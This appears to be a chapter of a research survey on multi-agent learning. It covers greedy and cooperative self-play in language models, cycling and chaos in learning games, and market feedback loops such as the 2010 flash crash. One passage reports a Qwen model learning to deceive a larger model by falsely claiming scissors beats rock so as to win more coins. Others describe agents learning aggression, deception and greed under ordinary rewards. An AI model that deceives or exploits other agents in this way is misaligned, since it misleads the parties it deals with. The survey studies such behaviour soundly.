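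Agents competing for a relative reward sometimes behave harmfully even when the reward does not favour it. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content, some of it harmful, and each knew the others' scores. The three agents that chose the least harmful content took the top three places. Nine of the ten earned less on average from their harmful choices than from their safest ones. Penalties did not make an agent choose more safely in the next round. These agents were not learning from their rewards, and an agent trained on them might have dropped the harmful choices because they lost points.

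El and Zou's experiment also used a relative reward, since a text only had to beat one other text in the audience's vote, but the model had no way to damage its rival.

### Evolving a reward for cooperation

Developers can also make an agent's reward depend on how well others do. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used evolution to set this dependence. Fifty agents played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned no reward. In Harvest, apples stopped growing back wherever the players had picked them all.

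Each agent learned from its own apples plus an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from what all five players had recently earned. The agents learned quickly within games, and the reward networks evolved slowly across games.

When players met at random and each reward network was selected on its own agent's score, the extra reward hardly helped. In Cleanup, agents with it did no better than agents without it, which ended up collecting no apples. Two other arrangements worked well. In one, called assortment, the program matched cooperative agents with each other, though agents matched this way still failed without the extra reward.

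In the other arrangement, all five players shared one reward network, and selection was based on the group's total. Players could then meet at random. The best network for Cleanup seemed simply to reward an agent when others earned something, while the one for Harvest was more complex.

How well each agent played was still selected by its own score, so cooperation did not require selecting everything by the group's results. But someone had to decide to select the reward network that way. The agents also had exact information about what every other agent had earned, which agents from separate firms usually would not have.

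### Language models trained against one another

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models resist selfish play because they start from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about fairness and trust. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by self-play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. All the models became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than greedy play would, but lost that advantage during training.

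In Trust-and-Split, one of the three games, each player receives a private rock-paper-scissors hand every round. Ten coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims some of the coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Each player averages 50 a round if the coins always go to whoever values them more, and 27.5 if both always claim everything. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

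Piche and colleagues also trained some models on the sum of both players' payoffs and others with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows average payoffs in Trust-and-Split.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
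| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Training on the sum produced the best partners and the easiest victims. Advantage Alignment gives up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection. An ordinary update makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out for the agent than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. Leaving out the discounting of rewards over time, the total is

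own advantage now + β × (other's advantage now) × (sum of own past advantages)

where β (beta) sets the weight of the second term. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive, and the update favours actions that help the other player. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative, and the update favours actions that hurt the other player. The result is close to tit for tat, which the agents learn without instructions. When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run became greedy.

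In the next experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that was not learning and was set to reason only briefly. After about fifty training steps, Qwen was earning more at the larger model's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the same training taught the learning model to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more.

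The remedy is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents, and an attempt with another model family, Olmo, ended in garbled text. The method also needs the other player's rewards during training, though not afterwards. A developer has those rewards when training two copies of its own model, but not when training against a competitor's model.

The same kind of competition can make a model better at unrelated work. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. After training only on these games, one small Qwen model averaged 44.5% on eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science, up from 34.0%. Training it instead to copy 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%. A Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions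 gained just 2 points from self-play.

Self-play also did better than training against a fixed opponent, which led models to exploit that opponent's habits. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win in that role is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each result with the average for the same game and role. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

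### Whether habits carry over to new tasks and partners

Liu and colleagues tested the models' reasoning and skill at games, but not whether they also became tougher partners. Hammond and colleagues note that people often treat a negotiation as though one side must lose, and bargain badly as a result. A model trained only on games in which one side must lose might do the same.

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) provides some direct evidence of such a carry-over. Agents played a series of games, starting with ones where defection was the equilibrium, and their payoffs fell by more than 27% compared with agents that had skipped the series. The agents had concluded from short games that cooperation fails, and they applied this lesson in games where cooperation could have worked. A different order of games might have had a better effect, but the study did not establish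 that.

Cooperative skills can also carry over to new tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used self-play to train three small models to work together, with detailed rewards for the information they shared. On seven collaboration tasks not used in training, these models scored an average of 3 to 3.6 points more per task, out of 100, than models rewarded only for the team's final result. The models rewarded only for the final result had also improved on their untrained versions.

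Agents that train together also have difficulty with new partners, who don't know the conventions they have developed. The usual remedy is to train with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that this often fails with partners the agent has never met. They had more success, including with human partners, when they made parts of the environment off limits during training, which exposed agents to many kinds of imperfect play. In *PopGen* (2026), a language model described different styles of behaviour and wrote programs that followed them. Agents trained with these programs as partners cooperated better with strangers, in four environments, than agents trained with other kinds of population. Both results suggest that the differences between training partners matter, as well as their number.

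Skills do not always transfer, even when the new task looks familiar. Baker and colleagues gave their hide-and-seek agents five new tasks in the same simulated world, and the agents did slightly better than the comparison groups on three. On a shelter-building task, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with no prior training, even though hiders had built shelters millions of times.

### From small games to deployed agents

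A small game can show that an ordinary reward is enough to produce aggression, deception or greed, even when no developer wants these behaviors and the agents don't start out with them. Researchers can also change one rule at a time and rerun the game to see which change removes them. Estimating how often deployed agents will behave this way is much harder.

One reason is that language models recognise famous games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on the prisoner's dilemma. When the moves were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated nearly every time, even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs or changed the story. When the names were "Circle" and "Square", all four models mixed the two moves erratically. Piche and colleagues called the moves A and B for this reason, so their results are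 less likely to depend on wording.

Models also differ widely in how much they cooperate before any such training. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Tests of general capability did not predict these rates, which changed unpredictably between versions of a model. Despite GPT-5 Nano's low rate, Piche and colleagues' Qwen model learned, in a single run, to exploit that model in Trust-and-Split much as it had exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

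Most of the games also have only two players and a clear score. Deployed agents deal with many parties at once, and Piche and colleagues point out that developers still train them mainly as though other agents were a fixed part of the environment. Deployed agents can still get into a social dilemma like the one in Harvest, where players who pick too fast leave no apples for anyone. In 2025, crawlers collecting training data sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

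Leibo and colleagues' two games suggest that a forecast about deployed agents should consider whether sabotage or teamwork is harder to learn, as well as who gains from each. For example, if an agent can jam a rival's queue with a single permitted command but needs a long negotiation to share the work, weak agents may learn to jam first, and more capable agents may be the first to learn to share.

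## Why agents that learn from one another may never settle

Agents that learn from one another may cycle through the same behaviours, jump between extremes or wander unpredictably for as long as they keep learning, even if nothing random happens and no single agent is faulty. People who forecast what agents will learn usually assume that the learning ends somewhere, ideally at an equilibrium.

### Two learners that chase each other

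The simplest case is a game called matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. In a security version, a scanner checks one of two servers each minute and an attacker probes one. If they pick the same server, the scanner scores 1 and the attacker −1; otherwise the scores are reversed. In the only equilibrium, each picks between the two servers at random with equal probability.

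Now suppose both learn in small steps. The scanner starts by checking server A 80% of the time, and the attacker starts with no preference. The attacker does better on server B, so it shifts toward B. The scanner follows, but by the time it checks both servers equally often, the attacker is probing A only 20% of the time. The scanner therefore keeps shifting until it checks B 80% of the time. By then the attacker is back to an even split and moving toward A, so the scanner starts to follow it in that direction.

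If the learning follows the replicator equation, with the shares now describing one agent's choices and not the types in a population, this never ends. Let x and y be the shares of the scanner's and the attacker's choices that go to server A. The product

x(1 − x) × y(1 − y)

stays constant. It is 0.04 at the start and would have to be 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the agents circle the equilibrium without getting any closer.

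Over a full cycle, though, each agent picks each server exactly half the time. The scanner's log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), rise when the attacker favours A and fall when it favours B, in proportion to how far y is from one half. The log-odds return to their starting value after a full cycle, so y's deviations from one half must have cancelled out. An attacker that knew when the scanner most favoured one server could win 80% of the time at that moment, but an operator who read a month of logs would think that both agents had found the equilibrium.

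The cycles grow when the steps are larger. Plotted in log-odds, the cycle is a closed curve. Each step follows a tangent to that curve, so it ends slightly outside it.

*Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* describes similar orbits in rock-paper-scissors for two agents that never forget past results. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports something similar in people. Randomly paired players in a laboratory experiment kept cycling as a group, although theory predicted that they would randomise.

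Cycling may be harmless in itself, but it can break a system whose design relies on an equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues give the example of second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But automated bidding agents that adapt to one another can be unstable and never settle on those bids.

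### A crowd that overreacts

The scanner and the attacker never agree, which is perhaps unsurprising given their opposed interests. But agents whose interests largely coincide can also fail to settle.

Consider a large crowd of agents that send data over two equally good routes. If a share x takes route 1, it costs x to use, and route 2 costs 1 − x. The best outcome for the crowd is an even split, at a cost of 0.5 each, and this is also the equilibrium. After every round, each agent multiplies its weight on each route by e^(−a × cost) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is multiplicative-weights learning, a standard method, and a is the step size. The share on route 1 in the next round is

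x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(2x − 1)))

The table shows the percentage of the crowd on route 1 when 60% start there.

| Round | Step size 3 | Step size 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 45 | 31 |
| 2 | 52 | 81 |
| 3 | 49 | 9 |
| 4 | 51 | 93 |
| 5 | 50 | 7 |

Both crowds overshoot because every agent responds to the same congestion at the same time. With a step size of 3, each overshoot is smaller than the last, but with a step size of 6, the overshoots grow until the crowd alternates permanently between about 93% and 7%.

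The step size that separates these two outcomes comes from a short calculation. The update subtracts a(2x − 1) from the log-odds of route 1. Near the even split, 2x − 1 is about half the log-odds, so each round multiplies the log-odds by

1 − a/2

The crowd settles if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be below 4. At a = 3, the factor is −0.5 and the error halves each round. At a = 6, it is −2, so the error doubles each round until the routes fill up and it can't grow further.

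Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues prove this, among other results, in *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019). In their model, routes also get slower as the number of agents grows, so doubling the number of agents on the same routes has the same effect as doubling the step size. A large enough crowd will therefore be unstable, however small a step size each agent uses.

They also prove that the long-run average share on each route equals the equilibrium share for any step size. The argument from matching pennies works here too, since the log-odds stay bounded. But the agents' average cost differs from the equilibrium cost. In the crowd that flips between 93% and 7%, each route's cost averages 0.5 over time, but most agents are always on the crowded route, so their average cost is 0.87. An agent that picked one route and never changed would average 0.5.

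With equal routes, the crowd at most alternates between two shares, but with unequal routes its behavior can become chaotic. Suppose the costs are 0.6x and 1.4(1 − x), so that 70% of the crowd uses route 1 at the equilibrium. The same calculation gives a limit of about 4.8, slightly higher than for equal routes. Just above this limit, the crowd alternates between two shares. As the step size grows further, the pattern takes four rounds to repeat, then eight, and keeps doubling until, from some starting points, it never repeats. Chotibut and colleagues prove that any pair of unequal routes becomes chaotic if the step size or the crowd is large enough. Paths from some different starting points then come arbitrarily close together and separate again, endlessly.

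Real agents may learn at different speeds. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that the crowd settles if every type of agent learns slowly enough. If every type learns fast enough and the routes are unequal, the crowd's behavior is chaotic, however much the types differ. In one simulation, 999 types of agent had 31 different learning speeds and 23 different starting preferences, and their choices were still jumping about after 20,000 rounds. The theorems don't cover a crowd in which some agents learn fast and others slowly.

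Bielawski and colleagues also found that the crowd always did worse when it was unstable than at equilibrium, but it sometimes did better in chaos than in a regular cycle.

### Chaos in games with random payoffs

Chaos can also appear with only two learners. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by the replicator equation. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the zero-sum version, a tie gives one player ε and the other −ε.

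When ties were worth nothing, the players' strategies followed regular paths around the equilibrium. Sato and colleagues then gave ties a nonzero value, ε, and tested five starting points. Three led to chaos when ε was 0.25 and four when it was 0.5. In the most chaotic case, a tiny difference between two starting points grew about tenfold every 37 units of the model's time. Regular and chaotic starting points lay so close together that it was impossible to tell in advance whether a given one would lead to chaos.

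Neither player lost by this on average, because the long-run payoff was the same as at the equilibrium, although it varied more. The crowd choosing between two routes was worse off, because all its members lost when they crowded together.

Sato and colleagues also suggest that chaos might be common among clever learners because an opponent that can extrapolate will exploit any regular pattern in how an agent learns. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners either reach an equilibrium or become chaotic, since in both cases the opponent has no pattern to exploit.

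Chaos arises more easily with more players. In *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks (2020)*, the dynamics of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where ties scored zero, were regular between two players but chaotic among three who all played one another.

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated games at random. Two players had 50 possible moves each, and the computer drew every payoff from a bell curve. Each player kept a score Q for every move, updated by

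new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + payoff of the move against the opponent's current mix

and played each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). The forgetting rate α (alpha) determines how quickly old results stop counting. If it is 0.1, a result from ten rounds ago has about a third of its original weight. The intensity of choice β (beta) determines how strongly a player prefers moves with high scores.

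Whether the players settled depended mainly on how fast they forgot and how closely one player's gain matched the other's loss. They usually settled when their memories were short and the game was nearly zero-sum, and usually ended in cycles or chaos when their memories were long and their payoffs were unrelated. In the chaotic games, a move could be popular for a while and then almost disappear, with the probability of playing it falling as low as 10^−72. The players' total payoff was steady for long periods and then fluctuated wildly.

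Galla and Farmer also varied the number of moves. Where chaos occurred, it tended to become more complex as the number of moves rose, taking more independent quantities to describe. They suspect that some games are unlearnable, meaning that any learning method would end in chaos, but they tested only this kind of learning.

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the work to games with more than two players. They simulated two to five players, with 500 random starts for each combination of settings. As the number of players rose, the players needed to forget faster and faster to be sure of settling. In the limit of very many moves and unrelated payoffs, they reach a single stable outcome only if

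α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The right-hand side is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. Zero-sum games show the change most clearly. With two players, any forgetting at all is enough, but with three or more, players who forget slowly may never settle.

Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is probably the norm in complicated games with many players. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that β, an agent's sensitivity to differences in payoff between its moves, rises as those differences shrink. The more opponents an agent has, the more their choices average out, and the smaller the differences become. With ten players and ten moves each, they shrink to about 1/32,000 of a typical payoff if the others choose at random. Agents that didn't become correspondingly more sensitive would choose almost at random and settle.

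Whether the players settle also depends on the payoffs. If players tend to gain and lose together and forget slowly, they reach one of many stable outcomes, depending on where they start. A team of agents with a shared goal is closer to this case than to the chaotic one, although it may settle on a poor outcome. Random games lack the structure of a market or a road network, so they are a guide to what is typical of games in general, not to any particular system.

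### Sudden shifts from small changes

The routing crowd changes from settling to flipping when its step size passes 4. Researchers call such an abrupt change in a system's overall behaviour a phase transition, a term from physics. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Leonardos and Piliouras in which the transition was caused by an exploration setting, which determines how often a learner tries actions that look worse than its current best. Changing this setting altered the number of equilibria and which of them were stable, and could leave the agents worse off by any amount.

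A small example shows how this can happen. Each agent in a large population can send messages in a compact format or in plain text. The compact format is worth 2 if the recipient also uses it and nothing otherwise. Plain text always works and is worth 1.5. The agents learn the average value of each option and choose each with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where T is the exploration setting. When the population settles, the share x that uses the compact format satisfies

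x = 1 / (1 + e^((1.5 − 2x)/T))

If nearly all agents start with the compact format, 99% still use it at T = 0.10 and 96% at T = 0.13, but almost none do at T = 0.14.

The reason is positive feedback. Each agent that tries plain text makes the compact format slightly less valuable to the others, so a few more of them stop using it. This process dies out when the setting is below about 0.139. Above that, it continues until the compact format disappears, and the average message is worth 1.5 instead of about 1.9.

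Turning the setting back down to 0.13 doesn't help, because by then, if an agent tries the compact format, no other agent can read it. An operator who tested 0.10 and 0.13 would have seen only a slight decline and had little reason to expect a collapse at the next increase.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

These examples don't show whether a better learning rule would always find an equilibrium. Several theorems limit what such a rule could achieve, but the limits are weaker than people sometimes think.

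Hart and Mas-Colell studied simple rules in 2006 in which each agent's next move depends only on its own payoffs and on what everyone did in the last round. As *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics (2023)* explains, they showed that no such rule is certain to lead to a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, in every game that has one. Failure may still be rare. The 2023 paper proves that when there are many more players than moves per player, one simple rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have a pure equilibrium.

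That need not contradict Sanders and colleagues, who found that more players made settling less likely. They studied agents that adjust probabilities gradually in games with many moves, and most of those games needn't have a pure equilibrium. The positive theorem also guarantees only that play eventually settles, which could take a very long time.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation (2022)* proves a broader result: in some games, every learning rule, continuous or step-by-step, must have some long-run behaviour that differs from the set of equilibria. This holds even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell's simple rules could not use.

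Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, examine the assumptions behind this proof. The proof uses one game with three moves per player, whose payoffs contain numerical coincidences that almost any small change would remove. It also uses a strict definition of convergence. Under this definition, a single measure of progress must fall until the agents reach an equilibrium, and it must have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

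Without those two conditions, agents can follow a simple rule that always converges, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But they would have to know where the equilibrium is, so working out even one step is as hard as finding the equilibrium. Computer scientists know no fast way to do that in general, even for two players.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that any learning rule that always converges to an equilibrium must involve steps that are too hard to compute, unless finding equilibria turns out to be easy. They prove this for two families of rules and explain why the usual methods of proof probably won't settle the general case. So the mathematics gives no reason to expect a practical learning rule to reach an equilibrium in every game, though such a rule could still work well in most of the games that matter.

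### Smaller steps, averages and optimistic learning

Biggar and colleagues list three kinds of game that have convergence guarantees: potential games, two-player zero-sum games, and two-player games in which one player has only two moves. In a potential game, a single quantity improves whenever any agent improves its own result, so agents that learn in small enough steps move steadily towards an equilibrium. The two-route crowd is a potential game, but it still flips or becomes chaotic because its steps are large enough to overshoot the equilibrium.

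The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps, and for a crowd of fixed size this works. But the developer of one agent may not know how many others will respond to the same signal. Chotibut and colleagues also consider agents that reduce their step size over time, as the theory of learning often recommends. A large crowd can still go through a very long chaotic period first, and if the crowd keeps growing, even slowly, the chaos can last forever. (Staggering the updates, so that not everyone moves at once, is another way to soften the crowd's response.)

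A second reply is that averages over many rounds still settle. This is reassuring if people care about the average, such as the total traffic on each route over a month. It is less reassuring for anything with a breaking point. A server that can handle 60% of the crowd will still be overloaded if the load averages 50% but reaches 93% every other round. In zero-sum games, agents can also use the average by playing a mixture of their past strategies. Training against stored older versions of an agent has a similar effect.

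Researchers have also changed the learning rule. In optimistic learning, an agent assumes that the latest change in payoffs will continue, so it counts the latest payoff twice and subtracts the one before. In matching pennies, this lets the agents anticipate each other's changes in strategy, so their cycle shrinks instead of growing. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary multiplicative-weights learning widens a small cycle by about 0.5% each round, while the optimistic version narrows it by about 0.5%.

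The same rule makes the routing crowd less stable. If the agents on two equal routes all extrapolate the latest change in cost, they overreact even more, and the earlier calculation gives a step-size limit of 4/3 instead of 4. An agent on the open internet may not know whether it is dealing with opponents, where the rule stabilises learning, or with a crowd, where it can do the opposite.

Forgetting has a similar drawback. It damps cycles by pulling agents back towards random choice, as Sanders and colleagues describe, but makes them worse at using what they have learned. Too much random choice also destroyed the compact message format.

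### Tests on language models

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems. They noted that most research on unstable learning had used small, abstract games and simple learning algorithms. Several studies have since looked for chaos in language models, but mostly inside a single model.

Two of these papers measure how a small disturbance spreads as a single model works. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models (2025)* adapts the Lyapunov exponent, the standard measure of how fast tiny differences grow, to a model's internal processing. *Chaos in reason (2026)* treats a model's written reasoning as a system that moves one step with each piece of text. A positive exponent would help explain why a slight rewording can change an answer, but it wouldn't show whether several agents that adapt to one another ever settle.

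*Numerical Instability and Chaos (2026)* examines rounding errors in language models at several levels of numerical precision. It suggests that these errors cause many failures in teams of agents whose models run on different hardware, and cites an earlier finding that teams built with AutoGen, a toolkit for connecting agents, failed to converge on 23% of collaborative tasks. The link to rounding errors is a hypothesis, though, and failing to agree on a task is different from continuing to learn indefinitely.

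No published test appears to have measured chaos in a population of language-model agents that learn from one another. Cooperation rose sharply in only some of Claude's donor-game runs, which could reflect chaos, two stable outcomes or chance. Tian's pricing agents are some evidence against chaos, since their prices became steadier as another model rewrote their shared advice.

Researchers could test for chaos directly by running the same population twice, with the same random draws but one changed message, and measuring whether the difference between the runs keeps growing. They would have to repeat this from many starting points, because Sanders and colleagues saw simulated players behave chaotically for a long time and then suddenly settle. Sanders's team counted a run as chaotic only if it had still not settled after 500,000 steps, far more than anyone is likely to run with language models.

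It is also unclear what step size would describe a language-model agent. Its weights may never change after release, yet it can switch to route 2 as soon as it reads that route 1 was crowded. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games (2017)* found that cycles and chaos are possible even with two players and two moves each, as long as the players switch quickly, whatever their reason.

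In the routing example, telling agents to take whichever route was less crowded last time works like an infinitely large step. If 60% of the agents start on route 1, all of them take route 2 in the next round, then all take route 1, and so on. Every round after the first puts all the agents on one route instead of half on each. A more capable agent might stay where it is because it predicts that the others will switch. But if the others run on the same model and make the same prediction, they will stay too, and the route will be as crowded as before.

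## How similar agents amplify price swings and runs

Agents in a market affect one another through prices, as agents choosing between routes do through congestion. When one agent sets a price, buys or sells, it changes the prices that the others respond to.

### A book for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook, for well over a million dollars, while used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen explained the prices in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, presumably to undercut it slightly. The rival, bordeebook, then set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and would have bought profnath's copy if a customer had ordered one.

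Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three rounds. Bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million when Eisen's lab found the listings. It peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, about what ten more rounds would produce. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. Under the same pricing rules, bordeebook's price would have passed its peak again after 51 rounds.

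Any two factors with a product greater than 1 would have caused the spiral. If profnath had undercut its rival by 25%, the product would have been 0.95 and both prices would have fallen.

In financial markets, the reaction to a price change is usually smaller than the change itself. Suppose that whenever a price falls by 1%, trading programs sell enough to lower it by another κ% (kappa), and then respond to that fall in the same way. The total fall is

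1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ)

If κ is 0.5, the programs double the original fall. At 0.8 they multiply it by five, and at 0.95 by twenty. At 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. It begins at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

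High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought some of these contracts, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Arbitrageurs also bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. But the high-frequency traders soon began to sell as well, and between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures price fell by about 3%.

High-frequency traders then traded largely with each other, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the worst fourteen seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, yet ended up with only about 200 more contracts than they started with, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

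The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, which counts a contract ten times if it changes hands ten times. For every 10,000 contracts that traders passed among themselves in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 more in the next, even though no new buyer had arrived. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

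At that point the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The futures price steadied and began to recover, but some individual shares and funds kept falling. One reason was that many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

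In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the futures trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classed the sixteen most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of what the fund wanted to sell. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell further. Yet the statistical relationship between their trading and price changes was the same during the crash as on the previous days.

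In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The abstract of the published version reports only that their trading pattern did not change. Both statements can be true, because selling quickly does little harm on an ordinary day but can deepen a fall when a much larger seller arrives. The sixteen traders all avoided holding many contracts, so they could pass the fund's contracts around but not absorb them.

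### Why a larger crowd may be no safer

If traders make different mistakes, many of the mistakes cancel out. Suppose N agents each estimate the value of a share. Their errors have a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is

s² (r + (1 − r)/N)

This comes from adding N variances of s² to N(N − 1) covariances of rs² and dividing by N². As N grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero while the first stays the same, so adding agents cannot push the variance below rs². The table gives the standard deviation of the average error as a percentage of a single agent's.

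| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 32% | 10% | 0.1% |
| **0.1** | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| **0.5** | 74% | 71% | 71% |

When agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a million agents' estimates is no more accurate than the average of two independent ones. In general, if the correlation is r, averaging the estimates of a very large number of agents is about as accurate as averaging those of 1/r independent agents.

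Prices respond to the total of all orders, so correlation between agents matters more as the number of agents grows. If the orders of 1,000 agents have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, their total varies about ten times as widely as it would if the agents were independent. Regulators who test one agent at a time can miss this effect. *Liquidity-Based Audit of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (2026) shows mathematically that agents can each pass an individual audit and still make the whole market fragile, because they respond to the same factors.

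### Household savings managed by AI

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, estimates the correlation for AI agents that manage people's savings. Let H be the chance that two random clients use the same provider, ρ (rho) the correlation between different providers' models, and h the share of the variation in advice that comes from each client's own circumstances. Then the average correlation between two clients' agents is

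r = (1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

In September 2026 one chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide usage, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli takes a ρ of 0.48 from earlier research and assumes an h of 0.4. This gives an r of about 0.49, so the views of millions of clients' agents vary like those of two independent investors. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would be only 3.5.

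In Kohli's simulations, the similarity of the agents' views did not make market-wide falls worse. The simulated agents traded twenty large US stocks, with underlying returns drawn from real data for 1990 to 2022. They had views about individual stocks, and many also followed automatic risk rules. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility rose, and 30% halved their holdings once a client's portfolio had fallen more than 15% from its peak. Clients consulted their agents more often after large price moves. The agents' trades moved prices, and those prices fed back into the risk rules.

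Kohli found that when agents managed 1% of the market, the five-day fall they caused exceeded 0.6% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Spreading clients evenly over ten providers made no difference. Agents usually sell one stock to buy another, so shared views mainly move money between stocks. But the risk rules make agents sell everything at once, and many of these rules trigger together because they calculate volatility in the same way from the same prices.

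Speed also affected the size of the falls. When an automated adviser with the same views reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates, it caused falls between half and two-thirds as large.

This kind of selling has a precedent in October 1987. Kohli recounts that investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in portfolio insurance, a formula that sold shares as prices fell, and that a handful of institutions did much of the selling. When Kohli replayed the returns of early 2020 with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall from peak to trough was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, the fall was 1.5 points shallower because the agents sold early and began buying again before the market bottomed.

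Concentration did matter when a single provider's model made an error. When the dominant provider's agents were mistakenly pessimistic for five days, they lowered the market by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same error occurred at one of ten equal providers.

Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change in the market-wide fall |
|---|---|
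| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| More personal advice | +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limiting agents' trading when it is unusually heavy | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The noise made agents trade so much that it cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. Combining three remedies had no measurable cost to clients, and the limit on trading applied on fewer than 1% of days when the other two were in place. More personal advice did reduce swings between individual stocks by about 10%, so a regulator worried about those swings would choose differently from one worried about a crash.

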